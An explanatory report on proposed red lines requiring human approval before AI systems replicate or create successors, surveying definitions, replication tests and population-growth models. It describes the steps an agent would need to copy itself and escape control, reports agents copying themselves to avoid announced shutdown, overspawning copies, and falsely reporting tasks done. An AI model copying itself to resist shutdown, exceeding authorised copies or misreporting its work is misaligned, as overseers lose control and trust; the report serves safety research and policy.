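# Requiring human approval before AI systems create other AI systems

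## What the proposed rule says and what counts as creating an AI

AI systems that can operate a computer can use it to create more AI systems. They can start other agents to share a job, copy themselves to other machines, or write the code that trains the next model. Several groups of scientists and campaigners have proposed that AI systems should take such steps only with a human's permission.

The best-known version of the rule comes from the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brought Chinese and Western scientists together in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that is "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and also "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". A red line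 here is a limit that no AI system may cross, whatever the benefit. The statement has four other red lines, on power-seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception, but only the one on copying allows an exception for human permission.

About two dozen people signed the statement, which has no legal force. IDAIS's list of signatories includes Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. It also includes the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield, the chief executives of the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and RealAI, and the head of research at ByteDance, but nobody from the large American AI developers. On the second day the scientists took their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials were enthusiastic, according to the organisers' announcement,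 *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

The signatories defined neither approval nor assistance. In ordinary usage, approval means that a person knows a copy is about to be created and agrees to it. "Explicit" means that the person has to state the agreement, so an engineer who tells an agent to finish a job by Friday has not agreed to ten copies of the agent. Assistance means doing part of the work, such as entering a password that the system does not have or supplying the machine on which the copy will run. This second requirement is harder to get around. A system can skip asking for approval or mislead the person who gives it, but neither will let it finish the copy if a necessary step is outside its reach.

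The words "able to" also make the sentence apply to what a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. Read strictly, a model with the skill and access to copy itself unaided already crosses the line, even if its developer has told it never to try. This is stricter than an ordinary permission requirement. It fits with the burden of proof the signatories placed on developers, who would have to show, by tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the line. Six months later, after a meeting in Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* named each country's own authorities as the audience for that demonstration.

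The first reason for the rule is that switching off servers stops working as a safeguard once a system can reliably copy itself elsewhere, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, warns. The second is that an agent that can start another with the same tools "does not merely persist; it reproduces", in the words of *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026). If each agent creates more than one further agent on average (a reproduction number above 1), the population can grow without limit. Finally, faults can pass from one system to the next because successors can inherit their predecessors' weights, code, instructions and working notes, as Cadotte points out in *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026).

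### The parts of an AI system, and how to count generations

The rule's scope depends on what "itself" refers to, and an AI system has several parts. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas the developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests. An instance is one running copy of a model, and a single stored set of weights can support many instances.

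An instance on its own only produces output in response to input. It becomes an agent when software, which engineers call a harness, connects it to tools, memory and instructions so that it can act towards a goal. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. Replication is when an AI system makes a working copy of itself. A successor model is a new model that an AI system trains or substantially helps to train.

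An AI system's generation is the number of steps between it and the start of a chain of creation. Suppose an engineer starts an agent, which is generation 0. The agent starts two sub-agents (generation 1), and one of them starts another (generation 2). Under per-generation authorisation, a human must approve each new generation before it is created or used. Under an advance mandate, the human gives permission once, beforehand, and sets how many generations may follow, how many descendants an agent may create and what they may do.

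The Beijing text is compatible with both case-by-case approval and permission in advance, since "explicit human approval" doesn't require a fresh decision for each copy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, favors permission in advance. It argues that agents replicate at machine speed, which leaves no time to decide each case.

A rule could also let agents create other agents freely and require permission only before a new agent acts. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) separates candidate agents in a sandbox (a closed test environment) from those given authority to act in the world, and counts only the latter as reproduction when assessing risk. On this view, which assumes that the sandbox contains the candidates, even a thousand of them are harmless until a person or an AI system gives one that authority.

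Engineers who build authorisation software need a more exact definition of a generation. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) tie each generation to its software and configuration, one parent and a serial number that is never reused. An agent that edits its own code and replaces its earlier version therefore starts a new generation, even though the number of running agents stays the same. An operator who restores an old version from a backup also starts a new generation, even if every byte is identical, because restoring the old files could otherwise bring back a permission that had since been withdrawn.

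Their work also shows a weakness in any rule that checks new agents one at a time. In their example, an agent that may spend up to 100 units produces two successors. Each successor passes the same check as its parent, so each receives the parent's allowance, and the pair can spend 200. If one may read sensitive data and the other may send messages outside the organisation, together they can do something nobody authorised, even though each approval was correct by its own standard. A human who approves each creation must therefore also keep track of what all the descendants still running can do together, a requirement the 2024 text does not mention.

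### Four acts that people call creating an AI

The mildest of the four acts is starting a sub-agent on the same model. For example, someone asks a coding agent why a large program keeps crashing, and the agent starts one sub-agent to read the error logs and another to go through recent changes to the code. This doesn't move any weights, and the sub-agents typically stop once they have reported back. It is unclear whether the 2024 text covers this routine practice. A sub-agent on the same model has, almost by definition, "similar" abilities, so on a literal reading each start would need a human's approval and help, and a standard feature of coding tools would cross the red line. But if "new AI systems" means new models, starting a sub-agent doesn't create one. The second reading is probably closer to what the signatories had in mind, given that their subject was catastrophic risk. *Law at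 the Speed of AI* draws the boundary differently. It defines a "replicant" as either a copy of an agent or a sub-agent with a different function, and both need authorisation.

An agent can also copy its own files, meaning the instructions, notes and code that distinguish it from other agents on the same model. Cadotte gives the example of a coding agent that is allowed to duplicate itself so that several copies can share a big job. A sub-agent usually receives only an assignment, but each of these copies starts with the instructions and notes that shaped its parent's behaviour. It is free to change them, so it can drift away from its parent, and it can make copies of its own. Research systems already work in a similar way. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, self-modifying coding agents pass changes in their code on to their descendants, and some become parents more often than others.

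The 2024 text is least clear here, because the answer depends on what "itself" refers to. An agent that duplicates its notes has copied itself only if the AI system is the agent rather than the model. The reasons for the rule do not settle the question either. The worry about shutdown carries less weight as long as all the copies send their requests to one company's model, because that company can cut them all off. The worry about inherited faults applies in full, since a bad instruction in the parent's notes goes to every copy.

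Most people use "AI self-replication" to mean copying weights to another machine, which the 2024 text clearly covers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term only for this act, in which an agent puts its weights, its application code and the software environment they need onto other machines without human supervision. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in a laboratory in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave an agent running on an open-weight model a single prompt, and it broke into a deliberately vulnerable server, installed a working copy of itself there and set that copy to attack the next server. The agent that broke in started a second agent to do the copying. Creating a sub-agent can thus be part of self-replication, and a rule that exempts all sub-agents would exempt the one that moved the weights.

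The experiment also shows why it matters that the Beijing statement requires both human approval and human assistance. The researchers explicitly approved the copying by telling the agent to replicate, but no person took part after the first prompt. The copying therefore crossed the 2024 line because it lacked human assistance, whereas a rule that required only approval would have allowed it.

Closed models such as Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so in other runs Air and colleagues had them install the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A Claude model that sets up a Qwen model has arguably created a new AI system, but it has not copied itself, and if the Qwen model is weaker than the Claude model, the phrase "similar or greater abilities" does not cover it either. The Qwen model is still an independent AI system on a machine whose owner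 did not ask for one.

Human engineers routinely move weights between servers without objection, but it is less clear how the rule applies when they give the job to an agent. For example, a company might have an agent keep enough copies of a model running as demand changes, a task that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses to test for self-replication. If the agent runs on the same model, it copies its own weights whenever it adds a server. The company approved the task in general terms, but it is unclear whether that counts as explicit approval of each copy, or whether an operator who set up the account has given assistance.

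The fourth act is training a successor model. If an AI system trained a more capable successor with no human involved, the 2024 text would clearly apply, both because the system would "improve itself" and because it would create a new system of "greater abilities". If each successor then trained a more capable one, the process would be recursive self-improvement. AI companies today combine human and AI work. The technology site Stuff reported that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, working under direct human supervision, generated 80% of the code that the company added to its production codebase in May 2026, up from less than 5% in February 2025. Building a new model takes more than code, and people still approve each round of improvement, which takes months or years. On these facts, the rule is satisfied because humans both approve the work and assist with it.

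The rule is worded as if an AI system does the creating and a human helps. In a laboratory where AI writes four fifths of the code, it is hard to tell who is assisting whom, and the rule sets no threshold below which the human share is too small to count. It also doesn't cover a model that trains a weaker one, although developers use large models this way to make cheaper versions of them.

A commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, is more optimistic about the definition. It argues that self-replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes, whereas "power-seeking" could mean almost anything from a persuasive answer to a request for more computing power. It recommends fixing one boundary where conduct is definitely acceptable and another where it is definitely unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between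 them case by case. This seems right for copying weights to an outsider's machine, but it is much less convincing for sub-agents and AI-assisted training, where most current activity falls in the grey area.

### How the wording has changed since 2017

The idea is older than the Beijing meeting. Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 that grew out of a conference in California, covers systems designed to "recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". Under the principle, such systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". It therefore already covers both better successors and more numerous copies. However, it does not mention permission, and it applies only to systems designed to improve or copy themselves. A general coding agent that turned out to be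 able to copy itself would fall outside it. The 2024 statement closed that gap by covering what systems are able to do.

In March 2025 members of a World Economic Forum council on AI, including Stuart Russell, published a shorter version in *AI red lines* (2025), which says that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". This version omits successor models and replaces the approval clause with the word "autonomously". The substitution is somewhat awkward because the article defines forbidden behaviours as those an AI system must avoid even when a human requests them, while the Beijing rule allows copying only when a human agrees and helps. The council members added that listing a red line did not mean they advocated writing it into regulation.

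The largest campaign so far, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began on 22 September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. It urges governments to agree internationally on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, this time including people from American developers, such as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton. The accompanying questions and answers give several examples of red lines, including a ban on developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", but the call itself does not mention replication. The organisers credit the idea to Chinese and American scientists and note that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line.

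The proposed rule differs from the Beijing text in two ways. It adds "significantly", which allows minor self-improvement and makes the rule easier to follow, but also makes compliance harder to measure. It also drops "assistance", so a system that could do every step of the copying itself but waited for human approval could pass, although it would have failed the 2024 test.

Statements from 2026 diverge further. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is stricter than any approval rule because it would forbid designing AI systems so that they can self-replicate or autonomously self-improve, even with permission. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) opposes fully automated recursive self-improvement unless there are means to monitor and halt it, but does not address copying. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of some twenty countries and of the European Commission issued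 *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which demands that AI remain under human direction, oversight and control but does not mention replication.

Three days later the organisers of the Global Call set out their own priorities in *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), written with AI Safety Connect. The main demand is to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely, with a common threshold that independent bodies verify. Copying is not among the priorities. Little more than three months before the Global Call's deadline, the organisers were still asking governments to open negotiations.

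## What an AI needs to copy itself, and what tests have found

The Beijing statement covers any AI system "able to" copy itself without human help, so testers can try to find out whether a given model can do this. The result depends heavily on how much of the work they leave to the model. Any current coding agent can copy a folder from one computer to another. It is a much longer task to get out of a company's servers without permission, find somewhere else to run and stay there for months, and each test so far has covered only part of it.

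### The steps in the chain

An AI system that copies itself without permission needs computing power for the copy. It can rent a server, which takes money and usually an account in somebody's name, or it can take over other people's machines.

It also needs weights to put there. An open-weight model can download its own, but a closed model would have to get them out of its developer's servers. That is probably the hardest step for a closed model, but it would only have to do this once, because every later copy would already have the weights.

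To run, the copy then needs a harness and software that loads the weights and computes the model's output (called inference). It must keep running when the machine restarts, rent on the machine is due, or the owner notices unusual activity. It must also be able to repeat the whole process from its new location, or the chain of copies ends after one generation.

An agent that can manage each step may still fail at the whole chain, because each step adds another chance of failure. If an agent had an 80% chance of success at each of five steps, and the chances were independent, it would complete all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Retrying helps with some steps more than others. An agent that fails to install software can try again after losing a few hours, but one that sets off an alarm while taking weights out of a laboratory may not get another try. A single model must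 also meet all the requirements at once. Testers may find one model skilled enough to spread and another small enough to run on a cheap device, but none that is both.

### Agents that copy only their text files

An agent that copies its instructions, notes and code, but not the underlying model, avoids much of this difficulty. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses such agents. Their text files are tiny compared with a set of weights. A copy needs an ordinary computer or a cheap rented server to run the harness, an account with a model provider and a way to pay the bill. It does not need stolen weights or specialised processors.

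However, the copies depend on the provider, which can cut them all off. The agent also has little control over the model. One commenter on the post points out that the agent can change its prompt at any time but probably can't do much fine-tuning (further training that alters the weights), because it relies on frontier models held by others.

The same commenter notes, however, that such an agent can switch models or harnesses almost as easily as it changes its prompt. If one company cuts it off, it can try another, or rent a server and run an open-weight model there, though this might make it less capable. The provider also has to recognise the agent before cutting it off, and a copy that pays its bills and sends ordinary requests may look much like any other customer.

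### Testing one step at a time

*RepliBench* (2025) is the most systematic attempt to measure the separate steps. It comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It starts from the unwanted outcome, an AI system replicating across the internet, and works backwards through everything that would have to happen first, a method similar to the fault tree analysis engineers use to study accidents. It identifies four necessary abilities: obtaining weights, getting a copy running on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines while staying out of human control.

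They broke these down into 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, an agent has to set up a copy of itself on another machine in a network, and the testers check whether the copy can do the same. In another, it has to open an account with a cloud company. The tests ran in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

None of the seven frontier models that AISI tested could do everything on the list. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when the testers used the hardest variants. These scores are pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This measure is lenient, because a model reaches 50% on a task if only about 6.7% of its attempts succeed (1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for a task like installing software, but generous for one where a guard might notice the attempts.

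The models did best on tasks with a well-defined interface. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, pick a machine of the right size and send cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the simulated identity check, which was like those banks run on new customers. AISI expected scores on this check to rise soon, because image generators had improved since the tests. The models also struggled to get past realistic defences around model weights and to set up a copy that reliably stayed running.

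Some of the failures had little to do with ability. Models reported tasks as finished without doing anything, noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on, or left out parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. The scores may therefore understate what the same models could do without their safety training. This matters for open-weight models because anyone who has the weights can try to remove that training. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, which evaluates models for laboratories and governments. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he says that "basically any strategy you Google" for removing a model's safeguards works.

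AISI concludes that a model that can't do all the tasks in the benchmark probably can't replicate on its own, but that a model that can do them all might still fail to replicate. The first claim depends on every task being necessary, and some can be avoided, so a low score in one part of the benchmark is reassuring only about the routes that require those tasks. An agent that runs on other people's devices doesn't need a bank account, so an identity check won't stop it. An agent that copies only its text files doesn't need to obtain weights.

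Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The tests were simplified tasks in controlled conditions, so the 60% is not an estimate of the chance that a model could replicate on the open internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that the institute thought models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". One reason was that they still had trouble getting and keeping access to new computing resources.

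### The Fudan studies and the argument over them

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had meanwhile tested copying as a single task and reached much more dramatic conclusions. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they noted that OpenAI and Google had given their flagship models the lowest risk rating for self-replication. The team used the companies' methodology to test two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. Both models made working copies of themselves.

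The researchers gave each model a harness with tools for operating a computer and told it to replicate. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that, over ten trials, Llama produced a separate, functioning copy in 50% and Qwen in 90%. The agents typically explored the machine, worked out what they consisted of, made a plan and revised it when something went wrong. Some stopped conflicting programs or restarted the system to clear an error. The team also tried two harder scenarios, one in which the agent had to notice an approaching shutdown and copy itself in time, and another in which it had to make a copy that would then copy itself.

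With only ten trials per model, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 81% for Llama and from about 55% to nearly 100% for Qwen, so the gap between the two models means little. The trials do establish that the task was possible for models well behind the frontier at the time.

*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a commentary on the study, calls the task rather trivial. It notes that an agent copied a running version of itself to another file system in roughly 30 steps, most of which involved writing code and using a command line, which language models already did well. The commentary also describes how often the agents succeeded in the two harder scenarios as unclear, and notes that the result fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation used by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates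 AI models. It accepts that the system copied both its weights and its harness and adapted to errors.

The two sides mostly agree about what happened but differ over how much of the process a system must complete before it counts as "self-replication". The Fudan agents got a copy running, but the researchers gave them the machine and access to the weights, and nobody was trying to stop them. Supplying the machine could also count as human assistance under the Beijing statement, and if so, the models did not cross the red line that the paper's title refers to.

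The group's second study, in March 2025, tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could copy themselves, including some that ran on models with as few as 14 billion parameters. According to *Self-replication AI already can do it* (2025), each model had ten attempts, and a copy counted only if it ran independently of the original. The larger sample addressed the complaint that the first study had tested only two models. The study did less to address the complaint that the task was too easy, because the agents still worked on machines the researchers had prepared.

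In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the American group Palisade Research tested a step missing from earlier work, having AI models break into other computers to copy themselves there. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reported the claim that this was the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. Critics replied that the researchers had told the models to replicate and pointed them at deliberately weak machines, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly".

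### Whether an agent would copy itself unasked

In nearly all of these tests, testers told the model to replicate. That is the right way to measure ability, but it doesn't show whether an agent would replicate without instructions. AISI reported in 2025 that there was no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

*Self-replication AI already can do it* recounts an experiment from the second Fudan study in which no user asked for a copy. The researchers left a file on the system announcing that the current version would be permanently shut down because of its self-replication risk, and some agents then moved themselves elsewhere. The study is sometimes cited against AISI's finding, but the two are compatible if "spontaneously" excludes responses to a threat that researchers wrote and put where the agents would find it. The experiment shows that some agents will copy themselves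 in response to such a threat, but it doesn't show how often anything like this would occur in ordinary use.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tried to separate the ability to replicate from the tendency to do so. It gave agents realistic jobs that involved making copies, such as starting enough copies of a service to handle changing demand. Because some copying was allowed, the study measured how often agents made more copies than the job required, and how many more. Under operational pressure, more than half of the 21 models tested exceeded the study's risk threshold.

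This is a better question than whether a model can copy itself on command, but the answer is hard to interpret. An agent might start ten copies when six are enough because it has misjudged the load, or because its instructions penalize slow service more than expensive service. Neither cause involves a drive to spread, but the cause may not matter much to someone who has to control the number of copies. An operator who approves "enough copies to meet demand" lets the agent choose the number, and many of these agents chose too high a number.

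The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in February 2026, also tests agents under threat of termination. The threat gives an agent a reason to copy itself that is unrelated to its assigned task, so these results are better evidence of how agents behave in a bad case than in ordinary use.

An agent inside an AI company might also start an unauthorised copy on the company's own machines, without moving the weights elsewhere. METR studied that possibility in 2026 with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, one tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining himself as an evil Claude and looking for a way to start such a copy undetected.

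### Anthropic's television boxes

When an AI copy runs in a data centre, the server's owner can see the bill and switch the machine off. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, by William Zhou and Daniel Freeman. The study concerns what they call a weight-based replicator, a kind of malicious software that carries a model's weights and the programs needed to run them from one household device to the next.

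The study divides the process into five steps, listed in Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026). The model finds a target on the network, gains the right to run code there, transfers its weights and supporting software, starts inference on the new device and tries to repeat the procedure from there. This chain is shorter than RepliBench's because a model that uses other people's devices doesn't need money or accounts. Anthropic tested different steps with different models on different equipment, and most of the confusion about the results comes from treating these experiments as one.

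In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, started inference on eight of nine types of hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The hardware ranged from small hobbyist boards and Apple computers to data-centre processors from Google and AMD. The model's success rate was 45% at first. When each generation passed notes to the next, the rate rose to between 61% and 84%, Centrum.cz reports. The improvement came entirely from these notes, which were kept in a text file, because the model's weights did not change.

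The experiment with the television boxes tested whether cheap hardware could run a reasonably capable model at all. The team bought fifteen off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and used them to run Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, which has 26 billion parameters. No single box had enough memory, so the researchers split the model across all fifteen. A language model computes its output through a series of layers, and each box held two of them, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) explains. Each piece of output therefore had to pass through every box.

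It worked, and the fifteen boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 18 words a minute. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Based on the speeds it measured, Anthropic estimated that Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours to set up inference on a new device, and the smaller Qwen model 28 to 51 hours. Tom's Hardware points out that conventional malicious software can start running within seconds of arriving on a device it was written for.

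For the last experiment, on spreading through a network, the team used eight simulated Android devices on Google's cloud instead of real boxes, and started an agent on the network. When GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, directed the agent, it completed the full sequence on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. That total of 39 devices out of 40 is good evidence that the individual step from one device to the next was reliable under these conditions. Five trials are too few to estimate precisely how often the agent would complete the sequence on all eight devices, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 28% to 99%.

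La Nouvelle Tribune reports that the simulated devices required no login, so the agent didn't have to perform a real break-in, and that the researchers described the result as an upper bound on real-world success.

GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, on each device instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. Switching off that server would have ended the spread. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but according to Tom's Hardware they couldn't make meaningful use of that option.

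The experiments therefore leave a gap between the smallest model that can do the job and the largest that the devices can run. GLM-5.2 has almost 29 times as many parameters as the model on the television boxes. A replicator would need more than 250 boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each to hold GLM-5.2 in its full form, even if all that memory were free, and each token would have to pass through every box.

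Anthropic expects small models to improve enough to close the gap. Its forecast uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of how capable a model is. The researchers extended the historical trend for small models and found that one in the 30-billion-parameter class could reach the necessary level by the end of 2026. According to the summary in The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, small weight-based replicators would follow soon afterwards.

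The trend is plausible, but the level that small models have to reach is much less certain. So few models completed the sequence that it is hard to tell how much general capability it takes, and the test left out security obstacles that would presumably raise the requirement. A model can also improve on a general index without becoming reliable at a long procedure in which one mistake ends the attempt. A more capable model of the same size would not run any faster on a television box.

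The forecast appears unconfirmed with a few weeks of 2026 left, since no such replicator seems to have been found spreading among household devices. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* reports that University of Toronto researchers built a laboratory prototype that ran open models on the machines it took over and got into 73.8% of an isolated test network within seven days. The test used a simulated company network rather than cheap household boxes. Canal told Engadget that the summer of 2027 would have been a more natural date to start worrying, but added that Anthropic probably had better information.

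Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, also expects self-replicating models to arrive. But Bailey does not consider Anthropic's demonstration full propagation, because it split one model across many devices, whereas a classic worm puts a complete copy of itself on each machine. Malicious software could also already run on many kinds of device. Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers that disrupted much of the American internet in 2016, did so, but people had to adapt it to each new type of processor. An AI system could do that adaptation, so attacks would take less human work but would not be different in kind. Bailey did not think that Anthropic had demonstrated even this "in a compelling way".

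The computing power involved is also modest. Anthropic's example was Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them Android TV boxes. A network that size could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, with fifteen boxes per copy. Together, the copies would produce about as much output as 40 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which would fit in five standard servers. Tom's Hardware argues that the constant traffic between boxes sharing a model would make them easy to detect. Anthropic was mainly concerned that such a network has no central point where anyone could switch it off.

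A practical attacker would probably not put a model on every device. Bailey expects something like a dropper, a small program that gets into a device and then takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Tom's Hardware describes a similar hybrid, in which ordinary code handles routine work and calls a model only when something unexpected happens. Such a network could take over thousands of devices while creating only a few new instances of a model, so a rule that counted copies of the weights would miss most of its growth.

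## How a population of AI agents grows, and what stops it

A chain of copying that starts with one agent may end after two or three copies, or it may continue until no machines are left to run new ones. The outcome depends mostly on the reproduction number, which is the average number of agents each agent creates. Epidemiologists use the same measure for infections, where it is the average number of people each patient infects.

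If each agent creates R others on average, the first generation averages R agents, the second R × R, and generation n Rⁿ. When R is 0.5, the generations average a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and the total, including the agent that started the population, averages two. For any R below 1, the population always dies out eventually, and the average total is 1/(1 − R), which is 10 agents at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. Above the threshold of R = 1, each generation tends to be bigger than the last, and the population can keep growing until something else stops it. At R = 1.1 the fiftieth generation averages 117 agents, and at R = 2 the tenth averages 1,024.

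An agent can start many sub-agents without causing this kind of growth. If a coding agent starts fifty sub-agents and none of them can start their own, the total stops at 51. An agent that starts only two will lead to a larger population by the fifth generation of sub-agents if each sub-agent also starts two.

The reproduction number, R, doesn't measure speed, since a generation may take seconds for sub-agents in a data centre and days for copies on cheap household devices. It is also an average, so an agent in a population with R = 1.4 may still create no others, and if that agent is the first, the chain ends at once. R depends on the agent's surroundings as well as the model. The same agent might spread easily through a network of unprotected machines but fail to spread through a well-defended one, and R falls as a growing population uses up the machines or money it needs.

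### Why safer agents may not make a safe population

In September 2026, Molly Wang of Imperial Business School in London used this threshold in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* to study how often a growing tree of agents causes serious harm. In the model, each agent with authority to act generates m candidate children on average, and a share s of them also receives authority. Candidates that stay in a sandbox don't count, so the reproduction number is R = m × s. If agents generate three candidates each, R stays below 1 when fewer than a third of the candidates receive authority.

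Each authorised agent also has a small probability, p, of causing serious harm. Wang calculates the chance that at least one agent anywhere in the tree does so. It is easier to start with the opposite, the probability h that the whole tree is harmless. The first agent has to be harmless, which has probability 1 − p, and so does the family that descends from each of its children. But each of those families is statistically just like the original tree, so it is harmless with the same probability h. If the number of authorised children follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, this gives

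h = (1 − p) × e^(−R(1 − h))

The largest solution between 0 and 1 is the probability of no harm. With p at 0.5%, the chance of harm somewhere in the tree is 1.23% at R = 0.6, 9.68% at R = 1 and 51.86% at R = 1.4. The last column of the table shows what happens if developers make every agent 500 times safer.

| R | Average number of authorised agents | Chance of harm if p = 0.5% | Chance of harm if p = 0.001% |
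|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | no upper limit | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | no upper limit | 51.86% | 51.10% |

At R = 0.6 the tree has two and a half agents on average, so the chance of harm is roughly two and a half times that of a single agent, and it falls in proportion as the agents become safer. At exactly 1 it falls only with the square root of p, so agents that are 100 times safer make the tree about 10 times safer. (The 0.45% in the table comes from this square-root rule.)

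At R = 1.4, making agents safer barely changes the chance that a tree eventually causes harm. About 49% of trees die out by chance, usually early on, and the other 51% grow forever. A tree that grows forever contains unlimited agents, each with the same small chance of causing harm, so one of them eventually will, and making the agents safer only delays it. A developer whose agents generate three candidates each would reduce the risk much more by authorising 20% of them instead of 47%, which lowers R from 1.4 to 0.6.

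This result assumes no limit on the number of generations. Real trees usually end because the job is finished or the budget runs out. If the R = 1.4 tree must stop after three generations of descendants, applying the same equation one generation at a time gives a 3.4% chance of harm instead of 51.86%. Making the agents 500 times safer then lowers that to about 0.007%. Safer agents are therefore well worth having as long as something reliably ends the tree. The 51% applies when nothing ends it, which is the situation the red line on replication is meant to prevent.

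The model also treats agents' failures as independent, which is doubtful for agents that run on the same AI model. If they only cause harm because of a defect they all share, a thousand copies might be not much more likely to cause harm than one, although the harm would be much worse. But a shared defect also adds a risk that remains even when R is low. If there is a 1% chance that such a defect exists and makes harm certain, the total risk is at least 1%, however few agents the tree contains.

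Wang's numbers come from solving an equation with chosen inputs. The study involved no deployed agents, and neither the 0.5% nor the 1.4 is an estimate for any real system. Wang describes the model as a diagnostic. For a safeguard that does not depend on failures being independent, Wang proposes a shared risk budget that agents would use up as they gain authority.

### Copies outside anyone's control

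*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "rogue replication" to mean a population of agents that sustains itself without authorisation and outlives the task that started it. The growth rate of such a population matters as much as the threshold, because defenders have to remove copies faster than new ones appear.

Suppose one copy escapes and the number of copies doubles every three days. The three-day figure is illustrative, because no one has measured such a population. It is close to the lower end of Anthropic's estimate for the Gemma model on television boxes. That estimate leaves out the time needed to find and break into a new device.

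In thirty days the population doubles ten times, so the single copy becomes 1,024. That is growth of about 26% a day (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26), so defenders must remove about 20.6% of the copies every day (1 − 1/1.26) just to keep the population level. If they remove only 10% a day from the start, the single copy still grows to about 43 in thirty days. The daily workload also rises with the population, from about two removals when there are ten copies to about two hundred when there are a thousand.

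Removing slightly more than the minimum shrinks the population slowly. If defenders remove 25% of copies a day, a population of 1,000 shrinks by only about 5.5% a day, and they need about four months to get down to the last copy. If they start a week later, they face five times as many copies. This calculation assumes that they can find every copy. If a tenth of the copies run where defenders can't reach them, that tenth keeps doubling whatever happens to the rest.

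According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a line of agents persists if it brings new copies online faster than others take them down. This is equivalent to having a reproduction number, R, above 1, because R is an agent's rate of copying multiplied by how long it lasts. In the example, each copy makes another about every 4.3 days on average. If defenders shut down the average copy sooner than that, R falls below 1 and the population dies out.

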